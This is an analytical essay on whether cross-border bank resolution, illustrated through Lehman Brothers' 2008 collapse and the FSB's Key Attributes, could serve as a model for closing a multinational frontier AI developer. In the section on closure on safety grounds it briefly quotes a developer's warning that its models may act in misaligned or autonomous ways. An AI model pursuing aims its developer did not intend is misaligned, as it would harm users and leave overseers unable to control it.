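# Cross-border bank resolution as a model for winding down a multinational AI developer

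## What resolution means, and what is being compared

Bank resolution is a procedure in which a public authority takes charge of a bank that is about to fail, keeps its vital services running and makes its shareholders and creditors bear the losses. Cross-border resolution applies this to a banking group with companies in several countries, so the authorities of those countries have to act together. Governments built most of the present system after September 2008, when the failure of the US investment bank Lehman Brothers set off separate insolvency proceedings in one country after another. An international standard from 2011, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*, sets out the powers a national authority should have.

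The companies that build the most capable AI systems have staff, customers and computing capacity in several countries. If one of them ran out of money or its systems turned out to be dangerous, a government that had to close it would face a problem that bank authorities have worked on since 2008.

### Bankruptcy, bailout, resolution and shutdown

Ferry Lane Payments, a small invented company, handles card payments for 400 shops and passes the takings on to them a few days later. One Friday it owes $100 million, with $40 million due to the shops and $60 million to its bondholders. Under the law of its country, the shops must be paid first. The business is worth $85 million if it keeps running and $60 million if it is closed and sold in pieces.

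In ordinary bankruptcy, a court stops creditors from seizing assets individually, and an official sells them and pays the creditors in their legal order. Ferry Lane's card terminals stop working. The shops eventually get their money, the bondholders share what remains, and the shareholders get nothing. Courts can also let a company keep operating while it reorganises and bargains with its creditors, as under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, but bargaining takes time, and shops that cannot take cards will not wait. The proceedings exist mainly for the creditors, and nobody in the courtroom is responsible for keeping the terminals working.

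In a bailout, the government puts in public money so that the company can pay everyone it owes. Ferry Lane opens on Monday as usual, and the shareholders may keep their company. Taxpayers bear the loss, and investors who lend to the next payments company have less reason to ask how risky it is.

In a resolution, the authority takes control on Friday evening. It cancels the old shares and leaves the shops' claims alone. It cuts the bonds from $60 million to $30 million and gives the bondholders all the new shares, worth $15 million. Regulators call this a bail-in. The terminals work on Monday, under new owners. The bondholders have lost a quarter of their money, but a piecemeal sale would have cost them two thirds of it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the Basel-based body through which the G20's financial authorities agree standards. Its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) formally defines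 resolution as managing a failing financial institution so as to limit the damage to the financial system and to public funds. Vital economic functions must continue, and shareholders and unprotected creditors must absorb losses in the order that a liquidation would follow.

A shutdown does not depend on a company's debts. Suppose Ferry Lane has plenty of money, but a flaw in its software lets thieves empty customers' accounts, and a regulator orders it to switch the system off. The shops lose their service as they would in a bankruptcy, but here the regulator has stopped it deliberately. The order doesn't change what the company owes, and whether its creditors get paid depends on how long it can survive without its business.

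| Treatment | Who decides | Card payments on Monday | Shops (claim: $40m) | Bondholders (claim: $60m) | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, with a piecemeal sale | A court | Stopped | $40m, after months | $20m | No loss |
| Bailout | The government | Running | $40m, on time | $60m | Pay $15m |
| Resolution | A resolution authority | Running | $40m, on time | $45m, in bonds and new shares | No loss |
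| Shutdown | A safety regulator | Stopped on purpose | Depends on the company's means | Depends on the company's means | No loss |

### Why banks are fragile, and why borders make it worse

Ferry Lane failed because it owed more than it owned. A bank can fail even when it owns more than it owes, because it borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Its depositors can withdraw their money on any day, while the households and companies it lends to repay over years.

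Suppose a bank has $100 of deposits and $8 of shareholders' money, which it holds as $20 in cash and $88 in loans. When withdrawals pass $20, it has to sell loans, and buyers who know it must sell that day may offer only 80 cents on the dollar. At that price, once depositors have withdrawn $52, the bank has sold $40 of loans for $32 and lost the shareholders' $8. Any further loss falls on the remaining depositors, so each depositor has a reason to withdraw early, even one who had thought the bank was sound. The resulting rush to withdraw is called a run. According to the Financial Stability Board, the Swiss supervisor found Credit Suisse non-viable in March 2023 on liquidity grounds, while its capital ratios were still above the legal requirement. The bank was then rescued without using its prepared resolution plan. Resolution authorities plan to act over a weekend because a run can empty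 a bank in days.

The failure of a global bank is a legal problem as well as a financial one. The bank has one name, shared computer systems and a central treasury that moves cash to where the group needs it, so clients in Singapore and London can reasonably think they deal with the same firm. Legally, though, the group is a parent company and its subsidiaries, sometimes hundreds of them, each with its own creditors, licence and supervisor. No global insolvency law exists, and no court has authority over the whole group. If Ferry Lane had a foreign subsidiary with $10 million in its account, the parent's creditors would want that money, but the subsidiary's creditors would have the right to be paid first, and a judge in their own country would enforce it.

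Regulators distinguish between home and host authorities. The home authority is in the country where the group has its parent company, and it supervises the group as a whole. Host authorities are in the other countries where the group does business. An authority's role depends on the bank. The Bank of England, for example, is the home authority for HSBC and a host authority for JPMorgan Chase.

These authorities work together by agreement and have no common superior. The G20 governments created the FSB in 2009 in response to the crisis, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Its members include central banks, finance ministries and supervisors from the main economies, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Its decisions are not legally binding, so an FSB standard takes effect in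 a country only when the legislature or a regulator there writes it into national rules.

Every year the Financial Stability Board (FSB) names the global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, whose failure could do damage far beyond their own customers. It named the first group in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The FSB uses a method from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision. The method scores banks on thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, ties to other institutions, how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services, and complexity. Banks with higher scores must hold a higher capital buffer, meaning extra shareholders' money in proportion to their risk-weighted assets.

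The November 2026 list has 29 banks, according to *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026). Only JPMorgan Chase must hold the 2.5% buffer. BNP Paribas moved up from 1.5% to 2%, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from 1.5% to 1%. Legal power over the buffers lies with national authorities, so the Federal Reserve sets those of the American banks. Portfolio reports that a top step of 3.5% is kept empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Banks on the list must also hold debt that an authority can write down or turn into shares, and must have group-wide resolution plans, usually called living wills.

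A bank that is not on the list can still be dangerous when it fails. In 2023 three unlisted American regional banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, failed within weeks of one another. The Financial Stability Board concluded that the authorities gave emergency protection to uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature less because of the banks' size than because they resembled other banks, whose depositors might also have withdrawn their money. The authorities had little resolution planning to rely on for any of the three.

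### The parts of a multinational AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Most of what outsiders know about the structure of such a company comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published its accounts in October 2026 to sell shares. Other developers are structured differently. Google, for example, builds its models inside a much larger company with other sources of income.

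The parent company, Anthropic, PBC, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake will choose a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic has subsidiaries and operations in the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Such a subsidiary typically employs local staff and signs local contracts, so local law governs both.

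The group's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The developer produces them through months of computation and stores them as files. A person could carry a copy in a bag, and anyone with a copy and enough computing capacity can run the model.

Computing capacity (compute) is the developer's largest expense, and it rents much of it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at most 27% of that went to running Claude for paying customers, up to $640 million to free access, and about two thirds or more to training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool, on four makes of chip, and has not disclosed how it divides the pool between research and customers.

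Amazon, Google and Microsoft own much of this capacity. Their customers can also buy Claude through an existing cloud account; the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). All three companies have invested in Anthropic and sell AI models that compete with its own. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, as well as notes it can convert into shares.

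The last part is the customers. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, largely on writing software and on office work. Many pay by the token, the small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. But five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

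### Two occasions for closing a developer

Financial failure here means the closure or rescue of an AI developer that cannot pay its debts. Published accounts suggest how this could happen. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers have made no comparable commitment and can cut their spending at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, concludes that slower demand would put heavy pressure on the company's margins. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026.

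That is a risk, not a forecast. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it was a year earlier. Muppidi and Hirsch put cash and readily accessible investments at about $132 billion at the end of June. From 2027, Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts, including one with SpaceX, on 90 days' notice.

The other occasion is closure on safety grounds, when someone with the power to do so halts some or all of a developer's work because they judge its systems dangerous, whether or not the company is solvent. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Misaligned here means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Anthropic also told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be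 too large to insure. A halt might stop the training of a new model but leave existing ones on sale, withdraw one model, or shut down all of them.

A financial failure and a closure on safety grounds could look the same at first to a hospital that plans its staff rotas with the model, but the authority would have different aims. After a financial failure, it would want the service to continue while somebody sorts out the debts, as at Ferry Lane under resolution. After a safety closure, it may have to stop the service itself or the research behind it. A safety closure can also cause a financial failure, since a company that has to withdraw its models loses its revenue and still owes its suppliers for the computers.

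### The argument from banks to AI developers

Financial law already serves as a model in debates about AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, rather than depend on the properties of a particular model. Their main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. At about that time OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when given more computing time to answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, so a limit on training compute would not cover such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or on compute. They note that American law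 has long regulated firms in financial services and insurance because the products change too fast to regulate individually. They take no position on which duties the rules should impose.

The G-SIB list similarly names companies, and being listed brings duties. Proposing that governments prepare for an AI developer's closure as they do for a listed bank's means choosing one set of duties. The argument for this choice has five premises.

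1. Unplanned closure across borders does avoidable harm. When a multinational company stops without preparation, people in several countries suffer losses that preparation would have spared them.
2. Powers and plans that authorities agree in advance reduce that harm.
3. Authorities will use those powers and plans in a crisis, when the decision is theirs to make and other ways out are on offer.
4. AI developers resemble global banks in the relevant respects, so that what works for a bank would work for a developer.
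5. Governments could build the institutions that AI would need: the laws, the expert staff, and the agreements between home and host countries.

The conclusion that governments should prepare, together and in advance, for closing a frontier AI developer depends on all five premises. The record of bank failures since 2008 is evidence about premises 1 to 3, while premises 4 and 5 depend on facts about AI companies and the governments that would have to deal with them. Each premise also has to hold for the particular situation being planned for, because keeping a service running and stopping it may require opposite powers.

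## Lehman Brothers in 2008, a global firm closed country by country

Lehman Brothers was one of the largest American investment banks when it failed on 15 September 2008. For years it had bought loans, packaged them into securities and sold them on. From 2006 it kept far more of the risk itself, in commercial property, loans to indebted companies and private equity, according to *The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2011). That paper is by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits and closes failed banks. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, another failing investment bank. Lehman's managers expected similar help if they needed it.

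Accounts of Lehman's size differ. The FDIC gives total assets of $639 billion at the end of May 2008, while the International Bar Association's *Caught in the Corporate Web* (2009) gives $691 billion at the time of the filing. The Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) counts 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries. The International Bar Association's newsletter counts about 7,000 entities in more than 40 countries, and at least 75 separate insolvency proceedings by October 2009. PwC (2008) told the court in the United Kingdom that ten of the companies were in insolvency proceedings there by October 2008.

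Most of the trouble arose between three companies. The parent, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc., managed the group's cash in New York and guaranteed many of its subsidiaries' obligations. Lehman Brothers Inc., the New York broker, traded for American customers, and Lehman Brothers International (Europe) did similar work from London.

### The weekend of 12 to 14 September

By early September Lehman had spent six months looking for a buyer or a large investor. On 7 September the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest companies in the American mortgage market, and lenders became more nervous about firms that held property loans. They withdrew short-term funding from Lehman and demanded more collateral (assets pledged against a debt).

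Officials planned for Lehman's last weekend in a few days. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine the collapse. *Excerpts from Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) describes a plan that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) drafted on Wednesday 10 September. They meant to summon the heads of the big Wall Street banks by Friday, with two hours' notice at most, and give the banks until Asian markets opened, on Sunday night in New York, to find the money for Lehman's rescue or closure.

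Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, told the twelve chief executives who came that the government would not contribute a penny. The banks agreed to put up at least $20 billion to finance Lehman's bad assets, so that Barclays, a British bank, could buy the rest. But the New York Fed also wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's trades, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. Under British rules, Barclays needed a shareholder vote to give such a guarantee, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British supervisor, would not waive the vote.

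American and British officials still disagreed about this when Valukas questioned them. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, believed the British government simply did not want Barclays to buy Lehman. The FSA answered that Barclays was one of the country's clearing banks and could weaken the whole British system if it took on too much risk. Christopher Cox, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said he had never found the FSA unreasonable.

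Lehman had started planning its own orderly closure, which would have taken six months and required loans from the New York Fed throughout. On Sunday the New York Fed said it would not lend without the Barclays deal, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 on Monday morning.

### What stopped working

Lehman's London company ran out of cash as soon as the parent stopped sending it money. The parent had collected the group's money in New York and sent back what each subsidiary needed. On the Sunday, it held back $3 billion from London and said that it was about to file for bankruptcy, according to *Untangling the mess* (Williams, 2011), which reports a talk by Tony Lomas of the accountancy firm PwC. Lomas led the administrators, the officials who run an insolvent British company under a court's authority. "When we took over this morning, there was no cash in the company," he told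 reporters that Monday, according to Personnel Today. He spent his first 48 hours raising $100 million, partly for wages. *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal* reports that the administrators also asked a New York court to order the return of $8 billion that they said had gone from London to the central treasury.

The New York Fed had not known how the London company got its money. Baxter told Valukas that he learned of it on the Monday, and that even then he assumed the Bank of England could lend to London as the New York Fed was lending to the New York broker. The FSA had asked whether the London company could borrow from the New York Fed and was told it could not. The New York broker borrowed about $28 billion on Monday night and kept borrowing until Thursday morning, giving it time to sell much of its business to Barclays before a court-supervised liquidation began on Friday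 19 September. The London company, with no lender, had gone straight into administration.

Clients of the London company could not get their own property back. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, kept securities there as part of a service that included loans and trade settlement. Much of that property legally belonged to the clients, and Lehman's creditors could not claim it, but the administrators still had to establish who owned what. According to the Basel Committee, poor records, the failed firm's claims against the client, and assets held through sister companies that are also insolvent all slow this down. The New York broker held some of the London clients' assets, so in January 2009 the administrators announced a claim against it, according to Global Insolvency's *Lehman Brothers*.

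A PwC spokesman at first expected that returning the hedge funds' assets would take several months. The administrators tried a scheme of arrangement, a court-approved settlement that binds even those who vote against it. In November 2009, according to Global Insolvency, the Court of Appeal ruled that they could not use one to return clients' assets. Later that month they offered clients an agreement to sign instead, according to Whittall's *Keeping the lights on at Lehman*. A separate dispute over client money went to the UK Supreme Court, which ruled on 29 February 2012, according to PwC's *General Update* (2012).

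American customers also had trouble. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles securities trades in the United States, would not keep handling the New York broker's accounts unless someone else took on the liability. Barclays refused, so the corporation cancelled the transfers that customers had requested and reversed those it had completed on Friday 19 September. According to the FDIC, this left $468 million of customers' assets that the law should have protected tied up in creditors' claims. A court did not restore the transfers until February 2009.

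Lehman's trading partners also ended large numbers of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or an interest rate. In a swap, one common type, two parties agree to exchange payments over several years. The parent had guaranteed its subsidiaries' swaps, so under the standard contract its bankruptcy counted as a default that let the other party end the swap at once, even if the subsidiary was still paying. American bankruptcy law stops most creditors from acting alone, but it exempted these contracts. Later reforms added a brief bar on such terminations, called a stay.

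The New York broker, for example, held contracts on CME Group's exchanges to offset energy trades made by other Lehman companies. When the trading partners ended those energy trades, the exchange contracts no longer offset anything, and the broker had to sell them while exposed to changes in their price. The trading partners had also lost their protection and had to replace it in the same week as everyone else.

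Shared staff and computers made each of these problems harder. The New York broker legally employed much of the group's workforce, including people in foreign subsidiaries, and owned and ran key computer systems that the whole group used. Traders could make a deal in one company and record it in another. After 15 September the other companies still depended on these people and systems, which now belonged to an insolvent company. Buyers then bought separate parts of the group. According to City A.M.'s *Administrators*, the Japanese bank Nomura bought the European share-trading business, which saved more than 2,400 jobs, and about 500 Lehman employees stayed to help PwC with the closure.

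The officials in charge had no duty to fix the group as a whole. PwC (2008) told creditors that the London court had appointed the administrators to get more for the London company's business and assets than a liquidation would have. Any money they recovered from New York left less for creditors elsewhere. The authorities in each country likewise put local interests first. On 15 September Japan's regulator stopped Lehman from taking the remaining assets out of its Japanese unit, an early case of the ring-fencing that later troubled resolution planners. The Basel Committee called coordination among the proceedings "limited, at best".

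### The 2009 protocol and what creditors recovered

On 26 May 2009, representatives of Lehman companies in the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a protocol for working together. The protocol was meant to serve all Lehman creditors worldwide, but it was a statement of intentions with no legal force. The International Bar Association reports that the protocol's promoters called it the first multilateral agreement of its kind.

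The signatories included no one from the United Kingdom, Japan, Switzerland or Bermuda, where Lehman companies were also in insolvency proceedings. The London administrators had reason to stay out, since they were already fighting the New York estate over $8 billion and their duty was to the creditors of one company.

The protocol did little for creditors who had dealings with more than one Lehman company. A business that owed $1 million to one of them and was owed $1 million by another had to pay in full, then wait years to recover a fraction of its own claim. The International Bar Association's newsletter argued that such a business should be able to cancel one sum against the other, and that the protocol left this out.

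How much a creditor recovered depended heavily on which Lehman company owed the money. The parent's plan of January 2011 estimated that senior unsecured creditors, who rank first among those without collateral, would receive 21.4% of their claims. Other unsecured creditors would receive between 11.2% and 16.6%, and holders of subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt, would receive nothing. More than two years after the bankruptcy, the parent had paid none of them anything, and advisers' fees had passed $1 billion. In Britain, PwC realised more than £36 billion, and many of the companies it handled paid over 100 pence in the pound, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers*. Many of those British companies had therefore been short of cash rather than assets, and their creditors' main loss was the delay in payment.

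### How the FDIC would have done it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the FDIC a procedure for handling large financial companies whose bankruptcy would threaten US financial stability. The Treasury Secretary can hand such a company to the FDIC, which may sell the business or move it into a temporary company, and may borrow from the Treasury to keep it running. In 2011 the FDIC described how it would have used the procedure on Lehman.

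In that account, FDIC staff are inside Lehman from March 2008, checking the living will that the new law would have required. In the spring, regulators tell the board that no rescue will come and give it until July to sell the company or raise capital. The FDIC thinks the directors would then have accepted lower offers. The state-owned Korea Development Bank reportedly suggested $6.40 a share when the shares traded at $17.50. If no deal follows, the FDIC invites bids in August. Bidders can offer for the whole firm and share the losses on its worst assets with the estate, or leave those assets behind. When Lehman fails in early September, the winning bidder takes over immediately and customers carry on with a new owner.

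The parent had about $210 billion in assets, and would-be buyers had doubts about $50 billion to $70 billion of them. To estimate what creditors would have recovered, the FDIC assumed a loss of $40 billion. Shareholders' equity of $20 billion and subordinated debt of $15 billion would have absorbed the first $35 billion. The other creditors, who were owed about $175 billion, would have lost the remaining $5 billion and recovered 97 cents on the dollar.

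The result depends less on the assumed loss than one might expect. The lower rows of the table below repeat the calculation for a complete loss on the doubtful assets.

| Loss on doubtful assets | Loss left for other creditors | Recovery per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (FDIC's assumption) | $5 billion | 97 cents |
| $50 billion | $15 billion | 91 cents |
| $70 billion | $35 billion | 80 cents |

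This method would need a loss of more than $170 billion to produce the recovery of about 21 cents on the dollar in the actual bankruptcy plan. Disorderly selling may account for part of that loss. But the FDIC also assumed that nobody would claim on the parent's guarantees. In the actual bankruptcy, the subsidiaries' creditors could do so, which meant more creditors shared the same assets. The calculation therefore overstates how much a better procedure alone would have saved.

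The choice of buyer is a weaker point. The FDIC assumed that Barclays would win the auction, and argued that sharing losses on the bad assets would have satisfied Barclays and its regulators. But in the FDIC's scenario Barclays takes over the parent's guarantees of its subsidiaries' derivatives, and in September 2008 Barclays needed a shareholder vote to guarantee Lehman's trades. With months to prepare, Barclays could have held a vote, but every lender would have learned from it that Lehman was about to fail.

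The FDIC saw that its early presence might alarm the market, and suggested keeping staff permanently inside large firms so that their presence would seem routine. It also conceded that the new American power might not stop counterparties from terminating swaps governed by English law. The London company would have remained subject to British insolvency law, so the plan needed the FSA and the Bank of England to cooperate, and the FDIC could only assume that early talks would secure their cooperation.

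Some economists would instead respond to Lehman by reforming bankruptcy itself. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, describe a proposal for a new Chapter 14 of the US Bankruptcy Code, for financial companies with more than $100 billion in assets. The chapter *Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, what lessons can be drawn?* calls the dispute over whether bankruptcy can handle such a firm "largely unsettled". Under Dodd-Frank, bankruptcy remains the normal route and the FDIC's procedure is the exception.

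### Panic or the lack of a plan

Lehman is usually cited as proof of the first premise, that unplanned closure across borders does avoidable harm, but much of the damage in September 2008 may have had another cause. Investors were already frightened before the weekend of Lehman's collapse. Merrill Lynch, another investment bank, sold itself to Bank of America that weekend, and the insurer AIG needed a government rescue within days because of its own problems. On this view, Lehman's bankruptcy was one shock among several, and it frightened people because they discovered that the government would let a large firm fail, which they would also have discovered under a better legal procedure.

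The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. Investors treat such funds almost like bank accounts, and those in the Reserve Primary Fund asked for about $40 billion back within two days. On 16 September the fund cut its share price from a dollar to 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $310 billion from American money market funds that week, until the Treasury guaranteed them. Yet Lehman's debt was only 1.3% of the Reserve Primary Fund. Even if the debt had been worthless, spreading the loss equally would have cost each investor little more than a cent on the dollar. The rush to withdraw, and the sales the fund made to pay for it, account for much of the rest of the three-cent drop.

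That supports the panic explanation, but it also shows how a better procedure might have helped. At the FDIC's estimated recovery of 97 cents on the dollar, the fund would have lost about $24 million, or 0.04 cents per dollar invested. Even at 80 cents, the loss would have been about 0.25 cents per dollar invested, too small to change the share price, which such funds round to the nearest cent. Investors might still have run, because they were frightened about more than one fund's holdings.

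Some of the other losses had causes other than panic. The London company had no cash for wages because the group kept its money in New York, and the New York Fed did not know this. The administrators needed years to return clients' property because Lehman's companies held assets and records for one another. The reversal of the American customers' transfers followed from a dispute over who would bear the liability. These problems could arise in a calm market, and someone who had mapped the group beforehand would have found them.

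However, Lehman's New York broker and its London company failed in the same panic, neither with a tested plan, and the broker did better because the New York Fed lent to it for a few days. A plan would have shown officials that London needed the same help, but it would have done little unless someone also provided the money. Lehman therefore supports the first premise for the direct harm to clients, staff and trading partners, but gives weaker support to the larger claim that a plan would have prevented the global panic.

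### The problems left for reformers

In March 2010 the Basel Committee made ten recommendations, several of which address specific failures at Lehman. It asked governments to let authorities move a failing firm's business into a temporary company and briefly delay the termination of financial contracts during the move. It also recommended that firms write plans for their own closure, that supervisors press for simpler corporate structures where a group was too complex to close, and that home and host authorities agree in advance on what information they would share. In the United States, the procedure for failed banks had not covered Lehman, and no single agency had been able to take charge of all the group's main companies.

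The Committee offered less on who should pay for a failure. It thought a broad international agreement on sharing the cost was unlikely in the short term, and its members disagreed about whether each country should make foreign banks keep separate money within its borders. Separate pools would have protected the London company from New York's decision to withhold $3 billion, but they could also leave the rest of a group short of cash when it was most needed. The Committee expected each authority to put its own taxpayers and creditors first in a crisis, so the reforms had to work even when governments did that.

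## The powers of a resolution authority and where in the group it uses them

In September 2009, a year after Lehman's bankruptcy and before the Basel Committee finished its recommendations, G20 leaders met in Pittsburgh and called for common tools to resolve failing financial groups and limit the damage. The FSB formed a steering group for this work in 2010, according to its *2025 Resolution Report* (2026). It adopted the Key Attributes in October 2011, and the G20 leaders endorsed them at Cannes the next month as "a new international standard for resolution regimes".

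The current text is the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The wording of its twelve attributes has not changed since 2011, though the FSB has added guidance on insurers, clients' assets and the companies that run payment and clearing systems. Attributes 1 to 6 concern a country's own law: which firms it covers, which authority is in charge, what powers that authority has, what happens to financial contracts, how the law protects creditors and where temporary funding comes from. Attributes 7 to 9 deal with cooperation between countries, and 10 to 12 with planning and the exchange of information.

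A national regime should cover any financial institution whose failure could be systemically significant, as well as holding companies, unregulated companies that matter to the group's business, and local branches of foreign firms. ASIFMA (2020), an association of securities firms in Asia, explains that the United States has one law for deposit-taking banks and another, the Dodd-Frank Act, for companies like Lehman's parent company.

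An authority should step in when a firm is no longer viable, or soon will not be, and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. Regulators call this the point of non-viability. The Key Attributes place it before the firm owes more than it owns and before the shareholders' money has all gone. Stepping in early leaves more money to absorb losses, but it takes the company from its owners while it is still worth something on paper. The FSB therefore asks for clear indicators of non-viability, but these are hard to apply in a run because figures on a bank's cash arrive late and nobody knows whether the bank's own rescue measures are working.

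### Taking control and moving the business

Once a firm is in resolution, the authority can dismiss its directors and senior managers and recover their bonuses. It can run the firm itself or appoint an administrator. It can also sell the business, merge it or raise new capital without a shareholder vote, which could otherwise delay a sale for weeks.

That power covers only the failing firm's shareholders. No authority has a standing power to override the buying bank's shareholders, and the Key Attributes do not provide for one, as the Financial Stability Board noted in its review of the 2023 failures. Barclays would therefore still have needed its shareholder vote to guarantee Lehman's trades, even if the United States and Britain had both adopted the Key Attributes in full by 2008.

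Other powers deal with shared staff and computer systems, which caused major problems at Lehman. The authority can require companies in the same group to keep supplying essential services to the firm in resolution, or to whoever buys its business. It can also buy services from outside the group. Firms' contracts with their main suppliers should stay in force during resolution and be transferable to a buyer.

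The authority can transfer a failed bank's assets and liabilities to a buyer without the creditors' consent, and the transfer does not count as a default under the bank's contracts. The authority usually transfers only part of the bank. Officials choose the parts needed to keep critical functions running and protect insured deposits, then add profitable businesses to attract bidders. The unwanted loans stay in the old company, along with the shareholders and the creditors who are to bear the losses.

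If no buyer is ready, the authority can set up a bridge institution, a temporary company that runs the business until one is found. In March 2023 the FDIC moved all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and nearly all its assets to a bridge bank, then sold the business to First Citizens Bank. That May it sold First Republic directly to JPMorgan Chase. Shareholders, some unsecured creditors and the industry-funded Deposit Insurance Fund bore the losses in both cases.

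Selling a bank in a few days is difficult because bidders need detailed information, and news that the authority is looking for bidders can start a run. According to the FSB, authorities prepare by keeping lists of possible bidders, having banks organise their records in advance and arranging for quick regulatory approval. For a bridge institution, authorities also need to arrange a licence, directors, cash and access to payment systems. Some countries let a bridge institution open before it meets the usual capital and liquidity rules.

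The authority can also close operations that are not critical. It can suspend payments to unsecured creditors, put bad loans in a separate company that collects on them over several years, and liquidate the rest. It should promptly pay insured depositors or move them to another bank, and give customers access to their payment accounts within about a week.

### Stopping counterparties from leaving

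These powers would not work if the bank's trading partners could end their contracts as soon as the authority stepped in, as Lehman's did when it failed. Under the Key Attributes, entering resolution should not by itself give trading partners the right to terminate, provided that the bank keeps paying and delivering what it owes. If a contract gives them that right anyway, the authority should be able to impose a stay, which suspends the right briefly, for example for up to two business days.

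The FSB attaches conditions to the stay because the right to terminate protects a counterparty against a bank that stops paying. The stay blocks only terminations based on the resolution itself. If the bank misses a payment or fails to deliver collateral, the counterparty can terminate the same day. When the stay ends, the counterparty can also terminate any contract that the authority has not moved to a sound company.

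The authority must also transfer all of a counterparty's linked contracts or none of them, which the FSB calls a "no cherry-picking" rule. Suppose a bank owes a pension fund $30 million on one swap, and the fund owes the bank $20 million on another. Under their agreement, the bank owes the fund only the $10 million difference. If the authority could move only the second swap to a buyer, the fund would have to pay the buyer $20 million and then claim $30 million from an insolvent bank.

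### A bail-in with numbers

A stay gives the authority a weekend or so to act, and a transfer requires a recipient. Very few companies could buy a global bank, so the plans for most banks of that size rely on bail-in, which keeps the bank in business under new owners.

Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 billion. It owes $880 billion to depositors and $60 billion to holders of bonds that the authority can write down or convert into shares. The remaining $60 billion is equity, the shareholders' money. Regulators measure equity against risk-weighted assets, a total that includes little or none of the value of a safe asset such as a government bond but may include the full value of a risky loan. This bank's risk-weighted assets are $400 billion.

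The bank then loses $50 billion on its loans. Its assets still exceed its debts by $10 billion, but this equity is only 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and few people would lend to it or leave large deposits there. The authority takes control and turns all $60 billion of bonds into shares.

| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
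| Deposits | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Bail-in debt | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Equity | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 15% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

The last row assumes that risk-weighted assets stay at $400 billion. The depositors have lost nothing. The bank has more equity than before its loss, although no new money has come in, because it no longer owes the $60 billion. The creditors who were owed that money now own the bank.

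The shares and bonds together could absorb a $120 billion loss before depositors lost anything, but a bank with no equity could not reopen. To reopen with equity of 10% of risk-weighted assets, or $40 billion, this bank could lose at most $80 billion.

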